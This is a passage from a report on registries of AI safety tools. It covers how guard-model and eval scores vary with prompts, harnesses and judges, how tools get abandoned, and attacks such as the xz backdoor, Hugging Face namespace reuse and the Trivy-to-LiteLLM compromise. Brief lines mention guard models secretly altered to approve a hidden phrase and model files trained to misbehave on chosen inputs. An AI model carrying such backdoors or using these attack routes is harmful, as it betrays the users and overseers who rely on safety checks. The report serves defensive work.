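One possible reason is the wording of the instructions around each prompt. Young tried seven versions of these instructions on five of the guards. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. If a registry published a score for ShieldGemma without the exact instructions, users might get a very different result.

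Wu and colleagues took the prompts in the second study from public datasets, so their results can't confirm Qwen3Guard's drop in performance on new prompts. There is decent evidence that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard do better than the older Llama Guard models on familiar material, but there is only one small test on unfamiliar material.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is harmless content that a guard flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. Suppose a video game forum gets 10,000 posts a day, of which 100 break its rules. If two of the guards made mistakes there at the same rates as in Young's test, the results would be:

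| | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged, out of 9,900 | 267 | 812 |
| Harmful posts missed, out of 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Accuracy on the forum | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy in Young's test | 48.4% | 82.8% |

Llama Guard now has the higher accuracy, although neither model has changed. Harmful prompts made up about 65% of Young's test but are only 1% of the forum's posts, so accuracy on the forum depends almost entirely on false positives. A guard that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate there, which is higher than either model.

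To choose between them, the forum has to decide how bad each mistake is. Hu uses a simple formula for the average cost of a guard's mistakes:

cost = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, and Miss is the share of harmful items it lets through. λ is the number of false alarms as bad as one miss. On the forum, WildGuard raises 545 more false alarms than Llama Guard and catches 56 more harmful posts, so it is the better choice if λ is about 10 or more. λ is probably that high for threats of violence, but probably not for posts about cheating in games.

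F1 weighs precision and recall equally, even when a user cares more about one of them. Two guards with nearly the same F1 can also annoy users to very different degrees. *Exstill* (2026), a paper from the makers of Polyglot-DC2-Guard, compared that guard with the 4B version of Qwen3Guard. Their F1 scores were within a point of each other in four groups of tests. But Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate.

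People also disagree about what is harmful, so they label datasets differently. Qwen3Guard has a middle category for disputed content, "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8B model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a dataset with strict labels. On the more permissive ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

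The report gives the model an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, but it uses the better of the model's two modes for each set. The strict mode alone averages 86.2 and the loose mode 86.3, both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard. A note under the table explains the method, but users have to pick a mode before they know which will do better.

Combining more measures into one score can make the score less useful. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) ranked guards by the average of five measures: two of security, plus delay, memory use and false positives. Meta's Prompt Guard came first because it is small and fast, even though it judged about 60% of the attacks to be safe. Only two of the guards, WildGuard and an early Llama Guard, were also in Young's comparison, and WildGuard was better at stopping attacks in both. With no guard, 23.7% of attacks on the test model in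 *SoK* succeeded. When the guards checked prompts, Llama Guard reduced this to 22.7% and WildGuard to 14.3%. When they checked the model's replies, WildGuard again stopped more attacks, but Llama Guard got the higher combined score because it was faster and used less memory. A company with plenty of computing power would be better off with WildGuard.

### Why evaluation harnesses disagree

Two evaluation harnesses can give the same model different scores on the same test. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared three popular harnesses and found that each used a different method to determine a model's multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness uses the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. Inspect uses the probability it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, from Stanford, joins each answer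 to the question and ranks the results. A model might assign a higher probability to a familiar false sentence than to a true one, but still choose the right letter when the options are listed together, so two people could publish different scores for it without either making a mistake.

Scoring code can also reject correct answers. If the target is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, one harness may accept the answer and another may reject it, according to *Rollout Cards* (2026). In a third, the comparison can crash, and the harness then records a zero.

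The opposite mistake happens too. OpenAI's simple-evals gives no marks to a model that hedges instead of choosing an option, but lm-evaluation-harness will probably count the answer as correct, because it ignores the reply and checks only which option the model gave the highest probability. When a question is too long for the model, some harnesses cut off the beginning and still log the result as complete. The user sees a wrong answer and can't tell that the model received only part of the question.

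Small differences matter most when harmful items are rare. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a developer's paper about its own guard, gives results from two harnesses on the same 945 chatbot replies, of which about 61 were harmful. One harness recorded fifteen more false positives and one more miss than the other, which reduced the guard's precision from 68.9% to 56.8%.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the score also depends on the software that gives the model its tools and decides when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with one such set-up and 55.4% with another. The paper notes that researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances.

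Even an identical set-up can give different results from one run to the next. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for models that use tools, ran one test 23 times without changing anything. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much noise, two runs of the same model would typically differ by several points. Part of the variation came from the model and part from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria each time.

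Safety tests often use a language model as the judge, and its instructions affect the scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had a judge mark the same stored answers from six models under twelve versions of its instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but those in the middle changed order. For requests involving copyright, the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points. Changing the judge has a similar effect. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: Evaluating Automated Safety Benchmarks for Small Language Models* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Llama judge on answers from 16 models. Their agreement was 0.75 on one benchmark and 0.81 on another, and the disagreements were enough to make the rankings unstable. A large gap between two models is therefore probably real, but when a listing ranks one model just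 above another, the difference may come only from the choice of judge or its instructions.

Even well-known tests can have faults that take years to come out. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source projects and runs the projects' tests on its fixes. Human reviewers had checked the problems, and AI companies widely used the scores to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A pinned commit doesn't protect against such faults, because it preserves the faulty tests too.

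### Tools that use the wrong method

A tool can also work as described but use a method that doesn't suit the job. *Risky Analysis* (2023), a report by the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, found many such cases among 18 AI governance tools, mostly guides and frameworks for assessing AI systems. Of these tools, 38% contained what the Forum called faulty fixes. The report also found 15 entries in the OECD's catalogue that used or mentioned three contested methods.

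One of these methods was the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Software can calculate this ratio correctly for a hospital or a bank in another country, but the 80% threshold has no particular meaning there. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to an AI system's decision, and their explanations can be misleading for complex models.

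The OECD replied that it could not vet every tool, which is reasonable for a catalogue of its size. But the Forum's complaint was about a few methods that recur in many entries, and a curator could search for those and add a warning without testing any software. The catalogue's current rules don't appear to provide for this. The two-year removal rule doesn't help, because a tool can be up to date and still recommend an unsuitable method.

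### What a registry could test

Testing guard models doesn't take much hardware or data. Young used a single data-centre graphics chip. Hu found that about 100 items from each of seven datasets were enough for a stable ranking of the models in the study. A registry could start with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, which would give each error rate a margin of at most about 4 percentage points. It should publish the two rates separately so that users can work out the consequences of mistakes for themselves.

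The prompts need to be held out, with the registry keeping them from developers and not publishing them while they are in use. They also need to be new in substance, so rewording well-known prompts is not enough. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that a test can be contaminated even if nobody has leaked it, because the model may have learned the public material that the questions came from. Young's test couldn't separate failures due to memorisation from failures due to harder prompts. The registry could help separate them by writing some new prompts in the style of the public ones and others in a less familiar style. If a guard failed on both, memorisation would be a likely explanation. If it failed only on the less familiar ones, they may just be harder.

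Open guards are easier to test this way than commercial ones because the registry can run the model on its own computers, so the prompts never reach the developer. Developers can also hold out data themselves. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its developers set one dataset aside and didn't use it until the released model was final, though outsiders have to take their word for that. Held-out prompts would not reliably expose a model deliberately altered to approve a secret phrase, since the testers would have to guess the phrase.

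The most useful check on an eval is for someone other than its author to rerun it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project for sharing evaluation results, describes such a rerun of three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun used different questions, even though both followed the same published recipe. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, all scored zero. In the rerun, the model answered and scored low, but above zero. Nobody could have found either fault from the published scores alone.

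A registry that can't afford full reruns can ask authors to store the model's answers. Dana, the researcher with the eval on combining medicines, could deposit all 300 answers with her listing. A reviewer could then run her scorer on them for almost nothing and read some of the verdicts. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, tests different scoring rules on the same answers in this way. Rescoring can reveal a bad scorer but not a lucky run, so for important results the registry should also ask for several fresh runs and publish the range.

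Each listing should also state what the tool is for. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards in eight fields and found that the best one depended on the field. Granite Guardian 3B came first in finance, MDJudge 2 in cybersecurity and LLM Guard in social media. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 81.6 in cybersecurity but only 13.8 on risks in computer code, though a buyer might assume the two are much the same. Performance also depends on the kind of text. Wu and colleagues found that WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4 on prompts to 59.6 on reasoning traces, the notes that some models write while working out an answer.

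A useful statement for a guard would list the languages, kinds of text and types of harm the guard covers, and the instructions and mode used to produce its scores. The developer could write most of this in a few minutes, and it would give the registry something definite to test. Anyone with suitable prompts can check a claim that a guard catches threats in English forum posts, unlike a claim that it is "state of the art".

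The main objection to held-out tests is that users can't inspect them. If the registry labels prompts wrongly or chooses them to favour a particular guard, nobody outside will know. Readers of Young's study face this problem, because Young withheld the detailed prompts to prevent misuse. They can judge the labels only from a few examples, some of which are doubtful.

*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, keeps its test set private despite this problem, on the grounds that contamination can't be undone once questions are on the web. Its leaderboard is public, and it releases sample questions that don't count towards the score.

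A registry could also publish a hash of its prompts and labels before testing, so that anyone could later confirm that it hadn't changed them after seeing the results. It could let an outside reviewer check the labels in confidence. It could replace the prompts every year and publish the old set in full. Developers could then look up every verdict that went against them, and careless labeling would come to light, though up to a year late.

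## What happens when a tool's maintainer stops?

A guard model or an eval that passes every check today will need work later. When a library it depends on changes, a user reports a fault, or a new kind of attack appears, someone with the right to release a new version has to respond. A project is abandoned when nobody with that right intends to respond any more. A finished project can look the same from outside, with no release for years, but its maintainer would step in if something broke.

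Some safety tools can be finished. A program that computes a hash from an image should give the same result in ten years as it does today. Guard models and red-teaming tools are rarely finished, because the models and attacks they deal with keep changing.

### How researchers detect abandonment

Researchers can't ask every maintainer about their plans, so they rely on public traces. Each kind can mislead them in both directions:

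| Measure | What it wrongly counts as abandoned | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last release | Finished tools, and projects that change their code without releasing it | Projects whose maintainers left recently |
| Archived status or a written notice | The occasional project that still gets small fixes | Maintainers who left without telling anyone |
| Unanswered issues and proposed changes | Projects that handle reports somewhere else | Projects that nobody writes to |
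| Gap between the installed and newest versions | Maintained projects whose users update slowly | Projects that will never have a newer version |

Estimates of how many packages are abandoned depend heavily on how inactivity is measured. Using a loose measure, *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted about 496,000 of 801,000 npm packages (62%) and 57% of PyPI packages as abandoned. The paper did not try to separate finished packages from abandoned ones and warns that its figures are probably too high.

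The version gap is the most misleading of the four measures. If a tool's maintainers stop work, no newer version appears, so every copy looks up to date. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) examined 11,047 packages from the Debian operating system whose upstream code is on GitHub. It scored each project mainly on its recent commits, with less weight on how the project handled proposed changes and very little on measures such as stars. Of the 9,918 packages that looked low-risk by version gap, 62.2% were high-risk on the new score.

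That share may be too high. The data contained no commits before the evaluation date for 3,056 packages, and the paper treated these as untouched for ten years. If all of them were among the packages that moved to high risk, leaving them out would reduce the share to about 45%. The score also doesn't account for finished projects. Its activity component includes the factor e^(−t/180), where t is the number of days since the last substantive commit. After a year without one, the component is at most 13% of its maximum, and after two years it is below 2%, whether or not anything needed fixing.

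Panter and Eisty also tested whether slow handling of proposed changes distinguishes declining projects from active ones. It did barely better than guessing, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 44% of the packages, nobody had proposed a change during the period, so there was nothing to measure. Archived status is more reliable when present, but only 5.7% of the repositories had it.

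### How common is it?

The most careful count of abandoned packages, in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, covers widely used npm packages. The researchers started with packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month from 2015 to 2020, then removed those with too little activity to judge, leaving 28,100. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had announced the end of maintenance, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years with none.

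By this standard, maintainers abandoned 4,108 packages in six years, or about 15%. The true number is probably higher, because the activity rule needs two years of data on either side and so could detect silent departures only in the middle two years of the six. Popularity made little difference, since the abandoned packages had about as many downloads and stars as the rest.

Ordinary packages do much worse. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) studied 403,048 libraries on Maven, the main archive for the Java language. It counted a library as abandoned if it had no release in the two years before September 2024, and 51% met that definition. Among libraries created from 2015 to 2021, about a quarter were abandoned within their first year and 40 to 48% within two. Frequent releases did not guarantee continued maintenance,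 as about a fifth of the abandoned libraries had averaged more than two releases a month.

Most safety tools probably resemble the typical Maven library more than npm's most popular packages, because many come from research groups and have few users. Guard models may be even shorter-lived, because *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found significantly higher turnover on Hugging Face than in traditional package registries.

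The Inspect Evals team cited Helm as a precedent when it left new evals in their authors' repositories. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (Mens and Decan, 2024) describes a study of 9,482 Helm charts in which around half of the software images the charts used were outdated. This suggests that spreading maintenance among many authors won't keep a collection current, though the figure doesn't show whether fewer images were outdated when the charts shared one repository.

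Many projects depend on a single maintainer and could be abandoned if that person quits. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (Zimmermann, 2020) examined about 50,000 packages that at least two active projects with different owners relied on. A third belonged to organisations with two or more public members. Of the rest, only a third had a second person who seemed able to change the code. That leaves about 45% of the packages with a single maintainer, and Zimmermann thinks the method is more likely to overcount maintainers than to undercount them.

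### Do users notice?

Most projects that depend on an abandoned package keep it. Miller and colleagues found 2,288 projects that relied directly on such a package when its maintainers stopped and whose own developers kept working afterwards. By September 2023, 419 of them (18%) had removed it, after an average of 13.5 months. Some of the others stopped development before removing it, so not all of them were ignoring a known problem. Developers responded more often to security fixes. Of the 3,857 projects that had to install one by hand, 1,720 (45%) did.

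A public notice that a package is no longer maintained helps users move on. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package with an explicit notice as one whose maintainers had gone quiet (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). If 18% of users would have dropped a package over some period without a notice, that ratio implies about 27% would with one. That is a worthwhile increase for a notice that can be one sentence long, although most users would still keep the package. The comparison is observational, and maintainers who leave a notice may also help users move on in other ways, such as suggesting a replacement.

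Few maintainers post a deprecation notice when they stop work on a package. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 118 developers of inactive packages that had no notice. More than half accepted that their package had reached its end, but 75.4% of all respondents did not intend to announce it. They mostly blamed a lack of time, and 38.1% did not know how to make an announcement. The paper reports that 1% of inactive packages have a notice, but its counts of 9,173 packages with a notice and 103,733 inactive packages suggest a figure closer to 9%.

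Developers often miss even a published notice. The same researchers surveyed 106 developers who used a package whose maintainers had announced its end at least six months earlier, and two-thirds of them did not know. Nearly 90% said they wanted to be told. The researchers got valid responses for only 5 to 6% of the 2,000 packages sampled in each survey, and people who answer such surveys probably care more about maintenance than other developers do, so overall awareness may be even lower.

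### Why age is worse for a safety tool

An abandoned tool becomes less secure even if its code doesn't change. People keep finding flaws in published software, and nobody is fixing the tool's. It can also keep its users from installing fixes to the packages it depends on. Suppose a red-teaming tool requires exactly version 2.1 of a library, and version 2.2 fixes a serious flaw. Users can't install the fix without editing the tool, and many won't know they need to.

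The tool's tests or training data also become outdated. WildGuard's lower F1 score on reasoning traces is probably an example, since that kind of text became common only after its release. WildGuard still works on the prompts it was built for.

Outdated red-teaming tools also tend to make models look safer than they are. Developers can train new models to refuse the best-known attack prompts, and an abandoned tool contains only prompts that have been public for years. Each new model will therefore probably score better than the last, even if it is just as vulnerable to newer attacks. An old eval is still useful for comparing models from different years, which requires the same questions each time. But its listing should give the date of the questions, so that nobody mistakes a good score for evidence that a model resists current attacks.

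### A guard model under a two-year rule

Suppose a university laboratory last updated a guard model on 1 February 2025. Under the OECD catalogue's two-year rule, the model stays listed until 1 February 2027. Someone who installs it the day before will get a model that hasn't been updated for two years of new attacks and dependency fixes, and the listing may look the same as it did in February 2025.

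A shorter deadline would catch abandoned tools sooner, but it would also remove more tools that are only paused. Hasan and colleagues defend their two-year cutoff by noting that only 6.6% of the libraries ever resumed after a longer gap. That percentage is of all libraries, though, including those that were never silent that long. A registry needs to know what share of silent projects return. About 26,600 libraries resumed after a gap of more than two years, while about 206,800 were silent at the end of the study, so roughly 12% of the libraries that had ever been silent for two years had come back at least once. About one in eight of the projects a registry removes under the OECD's deadline might therefore still be live, and some of the others might be finished.

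Labels are easier to undo than removals, so a registry can apply them much earlier. In the example, it could show the date of the last release from the start and write to the laboratory on 1 February 2026, after a year of silence. If nobody replied within a month, it could mark the model as unmaintained on 1 March, eleven months before the removal date. On that date, it would do better to keep the page, with the warning and a suggested replacement, than to delete it. People will still follow old links, and if the page is missing they won't learn why the tool has gone.

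### A census that anyone can repeat

ROOST's list, *awesome-safety-tools*, doesn't show whether the AI tools on it are still maintained. On 30 April 2026, it had ten entries under "AI for Safety" and eight under "Redteaming Tools", including Guardrails AI, LLM Canary, NVIDIA's garak, and Microsoft's Counterfit and PyRIT. It describes both Microsoft tools as ways to test the security of AI, but not whether Microsoft still maintains them. Entries do have room for a few words about a tool's condition, since the one for a social media spam filter notes that the current version is only a proof of concept.

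One person could check all eighteen entries in about a day:

1. Note the date and the commit of the list. Include every entry under the two headings, since a hand-picked sample can't show what share of the tools is abandoned.
2. Follow each link to the upstream repository and, if there is one, the package page. Record the date of the most recent release on either.
3. Record whether the repository is archived. Search the first ten lines of its introductory file for "abandoned", "deprecated", "unmaintained", "no longer maintained" and "no longer supported", the phrases that Miller and colleagues used, and read each match in context.
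4. Count the people, leaving out automated accounts, who accepted a change or published a release in the past twelve months. These are the active maintainers.
5. Take the ten newest issues from outsiders that are at least 30 days old, and count how many have a reply from a maintainer.
6. Mark a tool as ended if step 3 found a notice or archived status, and as maintained if it has an active maintainer who replies to issues. Mark the others as unclear, write to their maintainers and wait a month before deciding.

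The registry should publish the results in a public table with the date at the top, because they will soon be wrong. It should separately mark tools with one active maintainer, which may be in good condition but are the most likely to change category before the next census.

The census should treat guard models differently at step 2. A developer often publishes a model once and later releases a successor under another name, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, so the old model's page may not change even though the developer is still active. For each guard model, the census should record the date of the training data, if the developer gives it, and whether the family has a newer model.

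### When someone else registers the name

An abandoned account can be more dangerous than an abandoned tool, because on some sites a stranger can take over its name. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the owner's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), research for the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the same name and recreate the model's old address. Programs that fetch the model by name then download whatever the new owner has uploaded.

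Suppose a laboratory publishes a guard model at SafeLab/guard-1 and then deletes its account. Programs that need to download the model stop working, so their users at least learn that something has happened. But if an attacker registers the name SafeLab and uploads a file as guard-1, the same programs start working again, and many users will assume the problem has gone away.

An account takeover is harder to notice if the laboratory first moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nothing breaks. If the laboratory then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect ends and requests go to the attacker's file without interruption.

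Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose owners' accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of the names, uploaded a model with hidden code and gained remote access to the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could register.

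The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans every day for models whose owners have gone and blocks their deployment. The researchers describe no similar change by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

A related weakness remained in 2026 in the small web applications that people host on Hugging Face. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found that applications from different accounts can have the same address if the names contain hyphens. For example, if the address joins the account and application names with a hyphen, anna-lee's "demo" and anna's "lee-demo" would both become anna-lee-demo. The paper found nine websites, about 6% of those in its analysis, that still displayed a deleted application whose address an attacker could claim in this way.

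After an organisation on GitHub changes its name, anyone can take the old name and create repositories that override the redirects, according to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*. GitHub prevents this for some repositories by permanently retiring the combination of owner and repository name. It does so if people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before the change, if the repository passed a similar threshold for use in automated workflows, or if it contained a tool listed on GitHub's marketplace. A small, specialised red-teaming tool might meet none of these conditions, which would leave its old name open to reuse.

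Hosts can also correct ownership when someone asks. In May 2025 a Debian member noticed that Hugging Face already had an account named after the project, and nobody knew whose it was. *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?* (Kastner, 2025) reports that Hugging Face transferred the name to the project. The e-mail domain debian.org served as evidence, because Hugging Face automatically adds users with a matching address to an organisation's account, and Kastner had not been able to join the existing one. A hobbyist with a free e-mail address would have less evidence of ownership.

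Pinning a tool to a commit hash, as the Inspect Evals Register does, deals with most of the risk from someone else taking over the tool's old account name, because a request for the old commit fails instead of fetching the impostor's version. A curator who doesn't want to pin could at least check whether the account behind a link is newer than the listing. If it is, either the tool has moved or someone else has taken the name.

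### Who can take over?

Labeling an unmaintained tool is the easiest remedy, but labels don't reach everyone. SC Media's *NPM registry users download 2.1B deprecated packages weekly, researchers say* reports a security company's estimate, which included packages with archived or missing repositories as well as those officially marked as deprecated. Many of those downloads probably happen automatically when one package requires another, and nobody reads the page. The warning has to appear in the installer, or the maintainers of tools that depend on the package have to act on it. Notices could also suggest alternatives more often. Only 8.7% of the Python notices that Zhong and colleagues found named one, although 39.1% of the developers they surveyed knew of one.

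If people still need the tool, someone has to adopt it. Taking over the code is usually easy, because an open licence lets anyone copy it and continue under a new name. But existing users will keep installing the old package unless the registry gives the new maintainer control of the original name, and registries differ in how long they wait before doing so. Zimmermann reports that CPAN, the archive for the Perl language, informally allowed the old maintainer a year to respond, while the hosting site SourceForge allowed 90 days. Under GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy*, which covers account names, staff contact the owner twice and can release the name after about three weeks without an answer. A short wait gets users their fixes sooner, but maintainers could lose their projects while ill or on parental leave, and people with bad intentions could take projects over.

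PyPI's PEP 541 policy lets its administrators transfer a package name from an owner they can't reach. Even a friendly handover can require a PEP 541 request. In *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, a developer describes agreeing with a package's maintainer to take it over. The maintainer deleted the project instead of adding the developer as an owner, because both assumed the name would become available. It didn't, so the developer had to file a request even though the maintainer had agreed to the handover. A registry could prevent this mistake by offering a transfer whenever an owner tries to delete a project.

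Debian's maintainers can declare a package orphaned to tell other developers that it needs a new maintainer. According to Zimmermann, CRAN has a similar formal procedure, and volunteers can then ask to take over. Orphaning works well when the departing maintainer cooperates or the archive's staff are paying attention. A registry that only links to tools can't assign them new maintainers, but it can publish a list of tools that need one and link to a successor's copy once it exists.

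Community groups can take in packages before or after their maintainers leave. One such group, elm-community, began in 2015, when the developer of a widely used package for the Elm language had been silent for two months, leaving a trivial but necessary fix unmerged. Another developer set up a shared organisation and copied the package into it the same day someone suggested the idea. About six months later, the group gave each package a principal maintainer, because people had tended to assume somebody else would answer. Other members can step in if that person goes quiet, and the group replaces any maintainer who is absent for long.

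Vox Pupuli, which maintains modules for the server-management tool Puppet, had grown to 176 repositories and 139 collaborators by the time of Zimmermann's study. A similar group for the ReasonML language never agreed on clear rules for adopting packages, and took almost a year to adopt a very popular one whose author had stopped responding. These are individual cases, and the study didn't measure whether packages in such groups survive longer than others. A group maintaining AI safety tools would also need money for computing, because keeping a guard model current means retraining and testing it as well as merging fixes.

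The simplest precaution is to name a successor while the maintainer is still active. A registry could require every listing to name two people who can publish a release, and ask both each year whether they still can. They should preferably work for different organisations, because two students on the same grant may well leave in the same month. Choosing a successor early also leaves time to find out who they are, but this is no guarantee. The attacker behind the backdoor in the compression tool xz had won its maintainer's trust and become a co-maintainer. The registry could still list a tool with only one maintainer and note this in the listing, so that users at least know to have a replacement tool in mind.

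## How does malicious code reach tools that people trust?

The attacker behind the xz backdoor spent more than two years building trust before publishing it. xz Utils is a set of compression programs that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 its only maintainer was a volunteer, Lasse Collin. That October, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful fixes. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators later suspected were fake, complained that the project moved too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that he had little capacity to work on it. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and later published releases.

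Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a hidden way into computers through a program that administrators use for remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He reported it on 29 March, when most Linux distributions still had the new version only in their test editions. Collin had trusted a colleague with a long record of good work, and the distributions had trusted Collin's project. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed it.

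The same approach had worked much faster on npm in 2018. Dominic Tarr no longer used his package event-stream, which had more than a million downloads a week, and he gave publishing rights to a stranger who offered to maintain it. Within weeks the new maintainer had added a dependency that was later used to steal from users of a Bitcoin wallet. npm checks that whoever publishes a release has the right to do so, and this person did. The malicious code was public for more than six weeks before anyone noticed it.

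### Look-alike names

An attacker can publish a package under a name that people will misread without first earning anyone's trust. OSV's *Malicious code in anthropy (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a package with nearly the same name as anthropic, which programs use to call Anthropic's models. Anyone who loaded anthropy gave a remote attacker control of their computer. The package did nothing else, and its summary was "hello world".

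People who installed the package trusted its name. PyPI had accepted that name, so the only check left was whether users spelled the name they wanted correctly. A registry that links to the right page protects readers who follow the link, but not those who later type the name from memory. If the curator copies the wrong name, every reader who follows the link gets the impostor's package.

A model file can also be free of malicious code and still have been trained to misbehave on chosen inputs.

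### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Attackers can also break into the system that builds a project's releases, or steal the credentials it uses to publish them. In March 2026 a group did both, starting with a security tool.

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test each code change and often publish the result. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers still had access.

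At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, they used it to trigger the normal release process through one of Aqua's automated accounts and publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Users trusted that process, and nothing in it stopped a release that nobody at Aqua had asked for.

The attackers also redirected the version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in pipelines on GitHub. A tag is a readable label, such as "0.34.0", that points to a commit, and anyone with enough rights can point it at a different one. Aqua says in its timeline that the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags, but gives the number as 75 in its technical account. Projects that had used the same version for years began running malicious code without updating anything. The code stole passwords and keys before the real scan ran and gave its usual results.

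GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the redirected tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers locked the releases after changing them. If so, the badge was accurate, but the lock preserved the malicious version. Pinning to a full commit hash, as the Inspect Evals Register requires, would have protected a project from the redirected tags.

The attackers returned on 22 March and published two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for ready-made software environments. The next day they reached tools from another security company, Checkmarx, including the GitHub add-on for its KICS scanner. (Aqua's report mistakenly calls KICS an Aqua product.)

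LiteLLM, the package for calling AI models, was next. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the project's leaders, lists three mistakes the project made: its pipeline ran Trivy without pinning the version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, which the malicious Trivy could read.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they bypassed the official release process and that the source code on GitHub was clean. PyPI accepted the uploads because they were made with the project's credentials, and it had no way to detect that these were stolen.

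FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company was the first to report the attack to PyPI. The security company Integrity360 (2026) reports that a bug in the malware had crashed FutureSearch's system. Both this attack and the xz attack were caught because the malicious code slowed or broke a computer, which a more careful attacker might have avoided.

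The attackers then tried to suppress the public report. Hundreds of bots posted in the GitHub discussion, and someone used a maintainer's account to close the discussion as "not planned". PyPI could still act because FutureSearch had contacted it directly. A registry of safety tools needs its own way to receive such reports, since an attacker may control the tool's reporting channel.

By 27 March the campaign had spread further. *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, also lists packages from five publishers on npm and two versions of a Python package from the communications company Telnyx. TeamPCP is the group thought to be responsible.

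### How long were people exposed, and how many?

Published accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. The table adds figures from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) and Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* (2026).

| What people installed or ran | Source | Period of exposure (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Aqua Security | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 |
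| trivy-action | Aqua Security | 19 March, 17:43 to 20 March, 05:40 |
| Trivy from Docker Hub | Docker | 19 March, 18:24 to 23 March, 01:36 |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | LiteLLM | 24 March, about 40 minutes from 10:39 |
| The same | Integrity360 | 24 March, until 13:38 |
| The same | Kaspersky | 24 March, 10:39 to 16:00 |

LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes is hard to believe if the other times are right. It would mean PyPI blocked the package at about 11:19, but Integrity360 says FutureSearch didn't discover the problem until 11:48. About three hours fits better. Kaspersky says in one place that the packages were available for about five hours and in another that they were gone within three. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and that is the sensible period to use.

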